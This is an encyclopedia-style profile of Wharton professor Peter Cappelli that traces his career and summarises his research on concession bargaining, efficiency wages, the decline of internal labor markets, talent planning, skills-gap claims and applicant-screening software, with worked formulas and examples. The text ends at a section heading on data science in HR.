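# Peter Cappelli: Career and Work of a Wharton Scholar of Employment and Human Resources

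## Who is Peter Cappelli, and how did his career develop?

Peter Cappelli is an American scholar of employment who has taught at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, since 1985. He is its George W. Taylor Professor of Management and directs its Center for Human Resources. He trained in labor economics and in industrial relations, the study of how employers, workers, unions and governments settle pay and working conditions. Since the 1990s he has written mostly about human resources (HR), the part of management that hires, trains, assesses, pays and dismisses employees.

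Lately much of his public work has concerned artificial intelligence. The recent pieces on his author page, Knowledge at Wharton's *Peter Cappelli*, include a September 2026 podcast, "AI Is Changing Jobs, Not Eliminating Them," and an item on cheating in AI-assisted hiring. This work involves both machine learning and large language models (LLMs). Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases, such as which applicants will do well in a job. An LLM is an AI model trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to a prompt. Cappelli's first paper on AI in HR appeared in 2019, thirty-five years after his first journal articles, which were about unions and civil service pay.

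### Cornell, Oxford and MIT

Cappelli earned a BS in industrial relations from Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations in 1978. According to his *Curriculum Vita*, he edited the school's student research journal, worked summers as an editor on the *Daily Labor Report*, a trade news service, and served as a legislative assistant to the New York State Senate's labor committee. He had expected to become a lawyer but instead went to Oxford on a Fulbright scholarship.

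In a 2025 interview with Wharton's dean, Erika James, for Knowledge at Wharton's faculty series *What I've Learned*, Cappelli said he had gone to Oxford "with the idea of just goofing around for a while" and found that he had to enter a degree program. He studied labor economics at Nuffield College. He said the English version of the subject relied less on large data sets and statistical modeling than the American one did, and that researchers went out, got data and looked at it. In *Managing Without Commitment*, a 2001 profile in Wharton Magazine, he credited that training for his habit of choosing topics from practice rather than from academic debates, and added that he did not fit neatly into economics, sociology or psychology.

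Cappelli wrote his thesis on inflation, which he says more or less disappeared as soon as he had finished. He left Oxford with the thesis nearly done, spent 1982 as a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Sloan School of Management, and received his doctorate in 1983. He became an assistant professor at the University of Illinois that year, and Wharton hired him in 1985. In 1989, while on Wharton's faculty, he also taught at the University of California, Berkeley, as an acting associate professor.

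### Concession bargaining

Cappelli turned from inflation to the trouble American unions were in. For decades unions had expected to gain from contract talks, but around 1980 many began giving up pay, benefits or working conditions to save jobs, a practice called concession bargaining. An early and prominent case was the 1979 contract between the United Automobile Workers and Chrysler, and the recession that followed spread the practice. *Collective bargaining in 1982* (1983), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' review of that year's contracts, reported that unemployment was at its highest since 1940 and business failures were at their highest rate since the Great Depression. Some workers gave up improvements in pay and benefits for more job security and some voice in management.

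*Plant-Level Concession Bargaining* (Cappelli, 1985) examines why workers at some plants made concessions and workers at others did not, a difference that a recession alone does not explain. It covers the 1981 negotiations in meatpacking and tires, where about a third of the plants in each industry bargained over concessions. Cappelli hypothesized that workers conceded where layoffs or a shutdown were more likely. He could not observe that likelihood directly, so he used things that should affect it: the plant's age and size, its wages relative to others, and the kind of product it made. His regressions, on data from both unions and employers, supported the hypothesis.

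That finding fits an ordinary economic account in which markets put pressure on firms, which in turn put pressure on unions. In other early work, Cappelli argued that this account was incomplete. At MIT he had joined Thomas Kochan and Robert McKersie, two industrial relations scholars, and the three set out their argument in a working paper, *Strategic choice and industrial relations theory and practice* (Kochan, McKersie and Cappelli, 1983), which *Industrial Relations* published in 1984. Older theory treated pay and conditions as the outcome of outside forces, such as markets and social pressures, and gave the parties themselves no independent role. Kochan, McKersie and Cappelli argued that outside pressure is often too weak to dictate a result, at least in the short run, so managers and union leaders have real choices, which the three called strategic choices.

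They also argued that many important choices are made away from the bargaining table. Suppose a company has one unionized plant and one without a union, and decides to put its new production line in the second. The company does not negotiate over the decision, and American labor law does not require it to. The union's contract does not change, but a few years later the union has fewer members and less bargaining power. The framework therefore has three levels: business decisions at the top of the company, collective bargaining in the middle, and daily relations on the shop floor below.

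In *Strategic Choice and the Control of Labor Costs* (1987), McKersie and Cappelli collected the evidence for this view. Union members had fallen from about 23 percent of the labor force to perhaps 18 percent. According to the studies they cite, changes in the economy explained only about a third of the decline. Membership kept falling in the mid-1980s while the economy recovered, apparently for the first time in the modern period. In one business survey, 11 percent of employers sought concessions that their circumstances did not justify. In another survey, Cappelli and John Chalykoff found that firms whose main aim was to avoid unions opened many more plants than firms that focused on winning in negotiations, and were much better at keeping unions out of those plants.

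This is decent evidence that something besides the business cycle mattered, but weaker evidence that it was management strategy. If the economy explains a third of a decline, the other two-thirds could also come from labor law, workers' own views of unions, or jobs moving to regions where unions had never been strong. The people who proposed the framework and their close collaborators produced most of the direct evidence on strategy. McKersie and Cappelli also attributed more than half of the pattern of concessions to market pressure from foreign and nonunion competition.

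The 1987 paper also discusses job redesign at length. Job redesign means changing how tasks are divided among jobs, and it became important again when Cappelli wrote about AI. During the worst of the recession, managers wanted wage cuts because these saved cash immediately. But workers resisted wage cuts more than anything else, competitors soon obtained the same cuts, and unions pressed to reverse them when the crisis passed. Changes in work rules, which determine who may do which task, met less resistance and tended to last. One General Motors plant reduced its classes of assembly job from 75 to one.

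McKersie and Cappelli saw a disadvantage in this for skilled workers. An electrician can take that trade to any employer, but a worker who does the mix of wiring, plumbing and carpentry that suits one factory cannot move as easily. That worker comes to depend on what they call the internal labor market, in which a firm hires at the bottom, trains its people and fills higher posts by promotion.

### A test of why firms pay more than they must

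At Wharton, Cappelli kept working on pay and discipline in unionized industries. His best-known economics paper from those years is about why some firms pay more than they must to fill their jobs. One explanation is the efficiency wage, a wage above the market rate that pays for itself because people work better for it. In the "shirking" version of the theory, they work better because they have more to lose if they are fired.

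The reasoning takes only a little algebra. Let a job pay $w$, and let $e$ be what it costs a worker, in effort, to do it properly. The firm catches and dismisses a shirker with probability $q$, and a dismissed worker can expect to get $a$ elsewhere. Doing the job properly is worth $w - e$. Shirking is worth $(1-q)w + qa$. The first is at least as good as the second when

$$q(w - a) \ge e.$$

So workers should shirk less where the job pays well compared with the alternatives. They should also shirk less where other jobs are hard to find, because that lowers $a$.

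Testing this by comparing firms is difficult because a firm that pays well may also have better machines, closer supervision or more pleasant work, any of which could affect how people behave. In *An Interplant Test of the Efficiency Wage Hypothesis*, Cappelli and Chauvin (1991) avoided much of this problem by comparing plants within the same firm. For each plant, they looked at the relative wage premium, or how far its pay exceeded what workers could otherwise earn, and the rate of disciplinary dismissals, which they used to measure shirking.

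Both predictions held. Plants with larger premiums had fewer disciplinary dismissals, and dismissals were also lower where the labor market made it harder to find another job. The second result helps to rule out the possibility that managers' leniency, rather than workers' behavior, explains the differences in dismissals. When jobs are scarce, dismissed workers are easy to replace, so managers have less reason to be lenient. One would then expect more dismissals, but Cappelli and Chauvin found fewer.

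Another explanation is harder to rule out. A plant that pays well above the going rate can choose among more applicants, and the people it hires may need little discipline regardless of what they would lose if fired. The data also come from only one firm, and dismissals reflect only the shirking that someone noticed and punished.

Cappelli and Chauvin raise a different limit. They show that higher pay goes with less shirking, but not that it saves enough to cover its cost, which it must do to be an "efficiency wage" in the strict sense. In a hypothetical plant with 1,000 workers, each working 2,000 hours a year, a premium of one dollar an hour would cost two million dollars a year. If the premium prevented twenty dismissals a year, the shirking behind each would have to cost the firm 100,000 dollars for the policy to break even.

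### The Center for Human Resources

Cappelli received tenure in 1990 and that year became director of the research center he still runs. Wharton had founded it in 1921 as the Industrial Research Unit, and the Wharton Center for Human Resources' *About Us* describes it as the first research center at any business school. Its early directors, the economists Anne Bezanson and Joseph Willits, focused it on the economic and social problems of business. Wharton Magazine's *Labor Force*, a history of the center, says it influenced even the national definition of unemployment. In the 1960s its researchers produced a series of studies on Black workers in American industry.

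The center also took its present name in 1990. The Penn Libraries, which hold its papers, describe an accompanying shift in subject from industrial relations toward human resources and personnel management. Today the center runs a leadership conference each June and an academic conference each fall, and funds research by faculty and doctoral students. It also has corporate members. One of its groups, which dates to 1967 according to the Wharton Center for Human Resources' *Become a Corporate Member*, brings senior executives of major American companies together in closed meetings to compare experiences with HR and labor questions. This gives Cappelli regular contact with the people who make the decisions he studies, though the contact is with large companies, and with their executives more than their workers.

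His professorship, which he has held since 1998, is named after George W. Taylor (1901–1972), an earlier member of the unit. Taylor wrote a Wharton dissertation on labor relations in the hosiery industry and taught at the school for more than forty years. He was best known as an arbitrator, an outsider whom both sides trust to settle a dispute. General Motors and the United Automobile Workers chose him for that role, and he advised five presidents on labor, according to the Department of Labor's *Hall of Honor Inductee*. He settled 2,000 strikes, according to Wharton Magazine's *Father of American Arbitration*.

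### From unions to management

Government work had meanwhile led Cappelli to another subject, the skills of the workforce. In 1988 and 1989 he worked on the staff of a commission on workforce quality for the Secretary of Labor, Ann McLaughlin, who had studied in Wharton's executive MBA program. He told James that this work led to his next job. From 1990 to 1995 he and his Penn colleague Robert Zemsky co-directed the National Center on the Educational Quality of the Workforce, which the US Department of Education funded with $6 million over five years.

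As part of the center's work, Cappelli carried out the National Employer Survey with the Census Bureau. Labor economists mostly rely on household surveys, which record people's schooling and pay well but give poor information on how employers hire, train and organize work. The National Employer Survey collected this information from employers. Cappelli described the survey for other researchers in a 2001 article. By then, he was using employers' own data in much of his research.

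Cappelli has been a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit that circulates economists' working papers, since 2003. Research associates keep their professorships at their own universities, and the title reflects their standing among economists. He advised Bahrain's government on employment policy in 2003 and 2004, and Singapore's Ministry of Manpower as a distinguished visitor from 2008 to 2016. His honors include election as a fellow of the National Academy of Human Resources in 2003 and an honorary doctorate from the University of Liège in 2020.

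Judging by the list of his articles, Cappelli stopped writing about unions in the early 1990s. In the 1980s he wrote about airlines, coal mines, car workers and two-tier wage plans. According to an older version of his *Curriculum Vita*, he asked in the title of a 1991 chapter whether industrial relations had a future as a field in the United States. Over the next four years, his articles covered managers who lost their jobs, whether skill requirements were rising, and the "skills gap," the claim that job seekers or school leavers lack the skills employers need.

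His own explanation, in the Knowledge at Wharton interview, is that the thing he studied went away. When he came to Wharton, seven people there worked on unions, and at big companies the HR staff reported to the head of industrial relations, an executive vice president. Then employers stopped tolerating unions and the occasional strike. Cappelli now calls this a concerted effort to take the unions apart and attributes it to a shift in values. In 1987 he and McKersie were more guarded, describing managers as choosing strategies in response to a changing environment. But from the start he has emphasized what employers decided over what markets forced on them.

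As companies went on to restructure their white-collar ranks, Cappelli began to ask what would replace lifetime employment. He told Wharton Magazine that he came upon the question largely by accident. While writing *Change at Work* with several colleagues, about the corporate restructuring of the 1980s and 1990s, he began to think that the relationship between employer and employee was turning into a market transaction. His co-authors wanted to keep to the original plan, so he saved the idea for a second book, *The New Deal at Work* (1999), which he wrote on his own.

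## What do his main books say about the employment relationship?

In his books on employment, Cappelli keeps returning to one problem. A firm needs skills that take years to build, but it cannot be sure it will still need them once its employees have them, and it cannot stop those employees from leaving. In *The New Deal at Work* he explained how large American companies used to handle this and why they stopped. His later books deal with how to manage without the old arrangement and why so many firms manage badly.

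### How the internal labor market came apart

Under the old arrangement, the internal labor market, companies hired young people for their general ability and promoted from within. Pay depended on the job and on years of service more than on what a rival might offer. Cappelli (2000), in *The New Deal at Work*, an article drawn from the book, ties this system to unusually calm conditions. Regulation and weak foreign competition kept markets steady, so companies could plan managers' careers to match their long-term business plans. IBM made ten- and fifteen-year plans that proved accurate.

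Cappelli also describes the drawbacks and limits of this system. Companies hired outsiders only at the bottom, so unhappy managers could not move to similar jobs elsewhere, and fitting in could mean changing their politics and social attitudes. The system was also fairly new. As late as the 1910s, many factory owners had contractors run production in the owners' factories, and turnover was often very high. Cappelli thinks the "traditional" model may have lasted little more than a generation. By his rough estimate, only about 10 percent of private-sector workers ever had the full version, mainly managers in large, established firms. Production workers had a weaker version, in which employers laid them off in recessions but usually called them back.

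Cappelli dates the break to the recession of 1981–82 and lists six pressures that followed, starting with investors. Large shareholders and the threat of hostile takeovers pushed executives to put the share price first, and investors came to believe that job cuts raise it, although the evidence was mixed. Companies bought and sold whole divisions and outsourced others, which broke the career paths that ran through them. Competition sped up, so a drug company moving from physical chemistry to biotechnology needed different scientists at once and had no time to retrain its own. Teams and computer systems removed layers of middle management, which left fewer jobs to be promoted into. Reagan-era policy favored employers' freedom to cut jobs, while employment laws written for permanent staff gave firms a reason to use contractors. Finally, a large market of recruiters, staffing agencies and outsourcing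 vendors grew up to supply what firms no longer produced for themselves.

Some of these pressures look more like results than causes. Recruiters become more common because firms want to hire from outside, and then they make it easier for other firms to do the same. Neumark, an economist who surveyed 1990s research on job stability, had a similar reservation about the explanations offered at the time. He thought downsizing and the growth of alternative work arrangements showed how changes in employment reinforce each other more than what started them. Cappelli's account is most convincing if investor pressure and faster competition came first, but he does not estimate how much each pressure contributed.

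### Why outside hiring discourages training

A firm that trains a worker recovers the cost by paying that worker somewhat less than the work is worth for a few years afterward. A rival that has spent nothing on training can offer the worker more. If the worker accepts, the first firm has paid to train its rival's employee. As more firms hire this way, each has less reason to train, and those that stop training must also hire from outside.

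Hiring outsiders for senior posts also leaves fewer promotions for existing employees, so the ambitious ones start to look elsewhere. Cappelli notes that the revenues of corporate search firms tripled in the mid-1990s. He concludes that no single employer can restore the old system, because its competitors would have to promise not to poach its employees, and those employees would have to turn down better offers.

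Cappelli thought firms could still train people who were unlikely to leave, or arrange the work so that trainees produced enough to cover their cost while they learned. But he expected most employers to shift responsibility for training to workers themselves, many of whom were already turning to community colleges. He thought this would add to inequality because it favors people who can afford to invest in their own careers. In *Why Good People Can't Get Jobs* (2012), he started from this shift to argue that employers helped create the skills gap they complain about.

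### The dispute over whether careers had ended

Sanford Jacoby, a historian of employment, pointed out that people were not, on the whole, spending much less time with each employer, although one might expect that if the old relationship was gone. In Jacoby and Cappelli (2001), *Are Career Jobs Headed for Extinction?*, an exchange of papers, Jacoby described the changes as "of degree, not of kind." Among men aged 35 to 64, the share who had been with their employer for more than ten years fell from 50 percent in 1979 to 40 percent in 1996. For women of the same ages, it rose moderately. Companies such as Sears and AT&T cut many workers, but Home Depot, Lowe's and others were growing, and Jacoby argued that many of their new jobs would become long-term ones. In his view, employers had shifted more risk onto employees but had not abandoned career jobs.

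Cappelli accepted much of this, agreeing that plenty of "good jobs" remained, meaning full-time jobs with decent pay and benefits that last a reasonable time. He used "career job" more narrowly, for a job with long-term prospects of advancement inside one organization. He also argued that a stable job is different from a secure one. An arrangement can last a long time under constant threat, as when Scheherazade stayed with the Sultan for 1,001 nights while he threatened to kill her on each of them.

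The technical part of his answer was that average tenure can stay flat while jobs become much less secure. People leave jobs because they quit or because the employer dismisses them, and quits and dismissals tend to move in opposite directions over the business cycle. If dismissals rise and frightened workers quit less, the two changes can offset each other in the tenure figures. Cappelli cited three sets of data in which permanent dismissals rose through the 1980s and early 1990s while quits fell. In one study, the dismissal rate for workers aged 45 to 54 doubled. Jacoby had contrary evidence from a Census Bureau panel survey, in which the overall rate of layoffs and discharges held steady from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, though it rose sharply for workers in their late fifties.

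Cappelli's best evidence is about what employers did and said. In one Conference Board survey, more than two-thirds of large employers said they had stopped offering job security, and only 3 percent still offered it. In the American Management Association's 1996 survey, nearly half of companies had cut jobs in the past year, well into an economic expansion, and the average firm that made cuts was growing by 6 percent. These firms were replacing some workers with others, as one would expect if they were hiring from outside instead of retraining.

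Jacoby seems to have been right about the workforce as a whole, and Cappelli about the direction of change for managers. But "Career Jobs Are Dead," the title of Cappelli's reply, overstates the change. As Jacoby noted, managers had lost more long-term jobs than most groups but were still the most likely to hold one. Jacoby also expected low unemployment to push employers back toward offering careers, and cited a new Citibank development program for 10,000 managers. Cappelli replied that the companies he saw wanted to keep only their key people, and that hardly any made concrete promises about the future.

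### Talent on Demand

*Talent on Demand* (2008) advises employers on how to manage in this situation. Some had gone back to the planning methods of the 1950s, with lists of successors for each senior post and a "deep bench" of people ready for promotion. Others had stopped developing people and hired from outside instead. Cappelli thought both were mistakes. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he compared a deep bench to a warehouse full of unsold goods, but worse, because a firm has to keep paying people while they wait and the ambitious ones leave. A firm that only hires from outside depends on the labor market to have the right people at an affordable price whenever it needs them.

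He borrowed his alternative from operations research, the mathematical study of problems such as how much stock to hold. It assumes that the forecast will be wrong. A firm that predicts it will need 100 engineers should ask how far off that number could be and whether overestimating or underestimating would cost more. Cappelli calls the costs of having too many or too few people "mismatch costs."

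The reasoning fits in one line. Let $p$ be the probability that the firm will need one more trained person, $S$ the cost of being one person short, and $E$ the cost of having one too many. The firm should train that person only if

$$pS \ge (1-p)E.$$

In an invented example, a company thinks it is equally likely to need 80, 100 or 120 engineers next year, and it must decide now how many to train. Each engineer it trains but does not need costs it $60,000 in wasted pay and training. If it trains too few, it can hire the rest from outside, at a cost of $20,000 each in recruiters' fees and extra salary.

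| Engineers trained | Cost if it needs 80 | Cost if it needs 100 | Cost if it needs 120 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $0 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| 100 | $1,200,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $533,000 |
| 120 | $2,400,000 | $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 |

The best forecast is 100, but the company should train 80 and hire the rest if it needs them. By the formula, it should train a person only if the chance of needing that person is at least 75 percent, and the chance of needing the 81st engineer is only 67 percent. When Cappelli tells firms to "make and buy" talent, he means that they should train the number they are fairly sure of needing and hire from outside to cover the shortfall.

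The company can also reduce its errors. Suppose it has two divisions like this one, and their needs rise and fall independently. If each trains its own 80 engineers, their combined cost averages $800,000. If they train together and share, the best total to train is 180 and the average cost falls to about $578,000, because one division's surplus often fills the other's gap. Cappelli recommends this kind of pooling and complains that companies had decentralized so far that they no longer thought about it. Pooling saves less when the divisions all need people at the same time, as they may in a boom, and nothing if their needs always move together.

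Cappelli also suggests delaying some hiring decisions. A company that takes on 50 graduates every June could instead take 25 twice a year. It would need half as many training places, and it could change the size of the second group if business had changed. To keep people after training them, he suggests letting employees apply for jobs across the company, as the insurer Chubb did when it stopped requiring a supervisor's approval for a move. To reduce the cost of losing them, he suggests having employees share the cost of training, for instance by taking on development projects on top of their normal work. This costs the employer little, but employees work more in return for a chance of promotion, at a time when the employer promises them less.

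A review of *Talent on Demand* (2008) in *Ethos*, a Singapore public-service journal, complained that Cappelli describes Singapore's methods of developing officials without assessing how well they work. The reviewer also noted that the Singapore Public Service hires very few senior people from outside because its needs are so specialized. It makes sense for such an employer to train more people than it expects to need, and Cappelli's own method gives that result. If the two costs in the example are swapped, so that a missing engineer costs $60,000 and a spare one $20,000, the company should train 120. The method's arithmetic is sound, but its answer depends on the cost of staffing mistakes, which Cappelli himself said most companies' internal accounting was too poor to show.

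Cappelli thought Indian firms might be ahead in managing talent because skilled people were so scarce in India. He later co-wrote *The India Way* (2010) with Harbir Singh, Jitendra Singh and Michael Useem, and *Fortune Makers* (2017), about Chinese business leaders, with Useem, Harbir Singh and Neng Liang.

### Does it pay to give employees more say?

In *The New Deal at Work*, Cappelli saw a contradiction in employers adopting work practices that demand more commitment from employees while offering them less. In *Do "High-Performance" Work Practices Improve Establishment-Level Outcomes?* (2001), he and David Neumark examined whether such practices improve business performance. They studied self-managed teams, regular problem-solving meetings, job rotation, profit sharing and similar practices. Earlier researchers had often found that firms with these practices did better, but successful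 firms may simply be more willing to try new things, in which case the practices did not cause their success.

One remedy is to look at the same workplaces before and after they adopt a practice. Cappelli and Neumark (1999), in the working-paper version, took workplaces from the 1994 and 1997 rounds of the National Employer Survey and matched them to Census records of the same factories in 1977. They chose 1977 because American firms had hardly begun to use these practices then. Interest took off in the 1980s, when manufacturers started to copy Japanese methods. This gave them 433 factories to compare between 1977 and 1993, and 660 between 1977 and 1996. For the longer period, the comparison amounts to

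$$\ln y_{i,1996} - \ln y_{i,1977} = \beta P_i + \gamma\,(X_{i,1996} - X_{i,1977}) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is an outcome at factory $i$, such as sales per worker. $P_i$ is the factory's use of a practice in the later year, $X_i$ is other things that changed, such as its equipment, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything left over. Any permanent advantage of the factory is present in both years, so it cancels out in the subtraction, leaving $\beta$ as the effect of the practice.

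Most of the estimates for sales per worker were positive, but few were statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence on labor costs was clearer. Meetings, quality programs, team training and profit sharing were all associated with higher costs per worker, mostly pay and benefits. These costs roughly offset the estimated gains in sales, so Cappelli and Neumark found little effect on sales per dollar of labor cost, which they call labor efficiency. Combining practices didn't help either. Self-managed teams looked productive alongside profit sharing and did worse without it, but the total effect of having both was near zero.

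Cappelli and Neumark conclude that a firm can choose practices that raise its employees' pay without necessarily becoming less competitive. Their conclusion is reasonable but calls for some caution. The sample includes only factories that survived from 1977 into the 1990s, so it cannot show whether the practices helped or hurt the ones that closed. Cappelli and Neumark acknowledge that some factories probably did have profit sharing in 1977. Their failure to find an effect on efficiency also does not prove that there is none. In *How Workers Fare When Employers Innovate* (2003), Black, Lynch and Krivelyova likewise found that employers pay at least some workers more for taking part in such practices, but they also found more wage inequality where firms use them, so the gains may not reach everyone.

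### Accounting for people

Many firms cut training and replace their staff, which is puzzling if treating employees better need not hurt a firm. In *Our Least Important Asset* (2023), Cappelli puts much of the blame on financial accounting, the rules by which companies report results to investors. When a company buys a machine, it lists the machine as an asset and spreads the cost over the years of use. It does not own its employees, so it cannot list them or their skills as assets. It must count training as an expense in the year it spends the money, as it does with electricity.

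An executive who cancels a training program therefore raises this year's profit by the full amount saved. The damage comes later, as slower work, mistakes and resignations, and nothing in the accounts connects it to the decision. Leaving a job vacant is attractive for the same reason, since the saved salary is visible but the undone work isn't. Contractors are attractive too, because payments to a staffing agency usually count as purchased services rather than employment costs. A company that replaces employees with contractors can report fewer employees, even if the contractors cost more per hour, and investors who judge companies by sales per employee will see an improvement.

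Cappelli made an early version of this argument in 1999, when he wrote that newer financial measures penalize fixed costs, including investments in employees. The later book makes it central, but accounting rules alone cannot explain why companies changed, because wages and training were also expenses in the 1950s, when IBM was planning its managers' whole careers. The rules matter only in combination with the investor pressure that Cappelli dates to the 1980s. The international standards that listed companies in Europe follow also treat training as an expense, yet German firms still train apprentices in large numbers. Companies can also keep their own records of what turnover and vacancies cost, so executives who ignore those costs have either chosen to or not thought to look.

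Cappelli and Nehmeh (2024) offer another explanation in *HR's New Role*, a Harvard Business Review article. They attribute decades of cuts in pay, benefits and training to slack labor markets, in which workers were easy to replace. Now that labor is scarce, they argue, HR should concentrate on keeping people. The two explanations can both be true, because accounting hides the cost of losing employees and a slack market keeps that cost low. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If the labor market is the main cause, conditions for employees should improve whenever workers are scarce, regardless of the accounting rules.

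### The office

Cappelli's books on the office extend his concern with hidden costs to remote work. In *The Future of the Office* (2021), he set out the choices employers faced after the pandemic and warned that people who worked from home might lose out to colleagues who came in. *In Praise of the Office* (2025), written with Ranya Nehmeh, is more critical. They argue that remote and hybrid work weaken the ties between colleagues and deprive new employees of much that they would learn around experienced ones. In the best-known experiment on hybrid work, Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang (2024) studied 1,612 employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com, some of whom could work from home two days a week. Resignations fell by a third in that group, and its performance reviews and promotions over the next two years were no worse. This is evidence against the idea that hybrid work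 generally harms performance, but the trial did not cover people who never come in, and individual reviews may miss what a new colleague fails to learn.

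## How did his work on hiring lead him to write about AI?

Cappelli came to AI through an older debate about whether American workers had the skills their jobs required. In the 1980s many people in business and government believed, on poor evidence, that technology was making work more demanding. Researchers mostly counted the people in each occupation and treated growth in the skilled occupations as a rise in skill. That method can't detect changes within an occupation, such as in the tasks a machinist or a typist does.

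### Skills and office machines

Cappelli (1993), in *Are Skill Requirements Rising?*, looked at changes within jobs as well. He had data on production jobs in 93 manufacturing plants between 1978 and 1986, and on clerical jobs in 211 firms between 1978 and 1988. For production jobs he used Hay points, scores for how demanding a job is, which the consulting firm Hay Associates devised. If $s_j$ is the share of workers in job $j$ and $h_j$ is that job's score, the average score changes between year 0 and year 1 by

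$$\sum_j s_{j,0}\,(h_{j,1}-h_{j,0}) \;+\; \sum_j (s_{j,1}-s_{j,0})\,h_{j,1}.$$

The first sum is the change within jobs, and the second is the effect of workers moving between jobs. Counting occupations captures only the second.

Most production jobs had become more demanding, and this raised average skill requirements more than the shift of workers toward skilled jobs did. In a 1996 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Cappelli suggested that production jobs had become more demanding partly because plants had cut jobs in quality control and housekeeping and given those tasks to other workers. About half of clerical jobs came to need more skill, and the rest came to need less. New office equipment tended to accompany the declines in skill. Typists needed less skill once they had word processors, but bank tellers needed more after automated teller machines arrived.

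Hay points are an imperfect measure because employers use them to set pay. A manager who wants a raise for the staff has a reason to describe their work generously, and some of the increase may reflect that. Still, the clerical results are hard to fit to any simple rule about how machines affect skills.

### Gap, shortage or mismatch?

Cappelli came to think that most complaints from employers that they could not find skilled people were about something else, although the 1993 results might seem to support them. In *Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages and Skill Mismatches* (2014), a working paper that *ILR Review* published the next year, he separated three claims that people often confuse. A skills gap is a broad shortfall in basic skills, usually blamed on schools. A skills shortage is a lack of people for particular occupations, such as engineering. A skills mismatch is any imbalance between the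 skills people have and the skills jobs need, including a surplus.

He found little evidence of a skills gap or shortage in the United States and much evidence of a surplus, since the average worker had more education than the job required. Employers' reports often conflicted with better data. For example, Deloitte, a consulting firm working for a manufacturers' group, claimed that manufacturers could not fill 600,000 jobs, in a year when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 220,000 manufacturing vacancies in total. Recruiters' complaints about young applicants mostly concerned attitudes to work, as they had since the 1980s.

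Cappelli argued that low pay was one reason employers struggled to hire. When Manpower, a staffing firm, asked employers what was wrong with their applicants, almost 20 percent said people would not take the job at the wage offered. Only 5 percent planned to raise it. Machinists' pay had fallen by 20 percent in real terms over two decades, while manufacturers complained that too few students wanted to train as machinists. "You're just being cheap," Cappelli said of such employers in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton about his 2012 book.

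But the Manpower survey is weak evidence for a skills gap or for any claim about wages. Cappelli himself pointed out that the share of American employers reporting difficulty filling jobs jumped from 14 percent to 52 percent between 2010 and 2011, though the labor market had barely changed.

His other answer was that employers wanted experience they no longer provided because they had cut back their own training. They looked for people already doing the same job elsewhere, and their requirements had become very specific. One day in May 2014, Cappelli read the job advertisements on Monster.com for machinists who run computer-controlled tools. Every job required experience, and each had at least one requirement that none of the others had, so a machinist who qualified for one might not qualify for another.

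One reply in defense of the skills gap comes from the Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, who point out that the extra pay college graduates earn rose in the 1980s even as the number of graduates grew. This suggests that demand for skill was growing faster than supply. Cappelli answered that the extra pay had also grown because the decline of unions held down the pay of workers without degrees, and that graduates in jobs that need only a high school education earn little more than their colleagues without degrees.

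James Bessen, an economist who studies technology, argued in *Employers Aren't Just Whining* (2014) that average wages can hide a real shortage. When a technology is new, only some workers in an occupation have learned to use it, and their pay can rise while the average stays flat. This is a good objection to Cappelli's use of flat wages as evidence, but a weaker one to his remedy, since Bessen also thinks people learn such skills largely on the job.

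Cappelli's own paper contains the strongest evidence against his argument. In an international test of adults' skills, the United States ranked 17th of 24 countries in literacy and 22nd in numeracy. Cappelli noted that American students score about average, so adults in other countries must gain something after leaving school that Americans don't, perhaps training at work. Even if he is right about the cause, American workers still have weaker skills than those in most of the other countries. He also conceded that employers in the skilled trades had a reasonable argument, because high schools had cut back vocational courses sharply.

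*Skills Gaps*, a 2022 Congressional Research Service review, identifies problems with the evidence on both sides. Employer surveys often fall short of research standards and may not be impartial. Education is a doubtful measure of skill, and there is no accepted measure of whether enough people have "soft skills" such as communication. Cappelli's argument that schools have not generally failed holds up well, but he has less support for the idea that employers could solve most of their hiring problems themselves.

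### The software that screens applicants

Cappelli first made the argument for a wide audience in a 2011 essay in *The Wall Street Journal*. The next year, the columnist David Wessel reported in the same newspaper that many readers had written to Cappelli about something he had not expected, the software that employers used to screen applicants. This software stores job applications and filters them by set criteria before a person reads them. Cappelli took up the subject in *Why Good People Can't Get Jobs* (2012).

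Cappelli objected to how firms used the software after cutting their HR departments, but not to the software itself, since thousands of applications have to be sorted somehow. A manager who wanted to fill a job used to draw up the requirements with someone from HR, who would push back if they were unrealistic. Once that person was gone, Cappelli told Knowledge at Wharton, the manager's requirements went into the software unchecked, and people rarely saw the applicants until the end of the process.

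A reasonable-looking list of job requirements can eliminate almost everyone. Suppose 500 people apply and 60 percent of them meet any given requirement. If the requirements are unrelated, a filter with four of them passes about 65 people, and a filter with twelve passes about one. Real requirements overlap, so more people would get through, but the filter would still treat an applicant who meets eleven of the twelve the same as one who meets none, while a person reading the applications would probably interview the first.

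In 2012 Cappelli's evidence on software was largely anecdotal. Joseph Fuller and colleagues at Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture later surveyed employers for *Hidden Workers* (2021). Of those they asked, 88 percent agreed that their systems rejected qualified, highly skilled candidates who did not match the exact criteria. This is still employers' opinion, but it is more believable than their complaints about applicants because they are criticizing their own practices.

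By July 2019 the job market had changed and unemployment was 3.7 percent, but employers were again saying that they could not find qualified people. Cappelli told Knowledge at Wharton that the economy had less to do with this than people liked to think. He wanted firms to make hiring more structured and bring back trained recruiters.

He made the full case in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Your Approach to Hiring Is All Wrong* (2019). American employers spent an average of $4,129 to fill a job, but only about a third of them said they checked whether their hiring methods produced good employees, and few of those checked carefully. Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Doing a Lousy Job in How They Hire?* (2019), a blog post about the article, notes that economic models usually assume profit-seeking firms will find cost-effective ways to hire. Vendors were also selling new tests, such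 as computer games that supposedly identify good candidates. Cappelli warned that few of these tests had been checked against people's later performance at work.

Cappelli's work on hiring bears on machine learning because a program that learns to pick good employees needs past records of who was hired and how they turned out. By his account, most firms had never compared the two.

### Four obstacles to data science in HR

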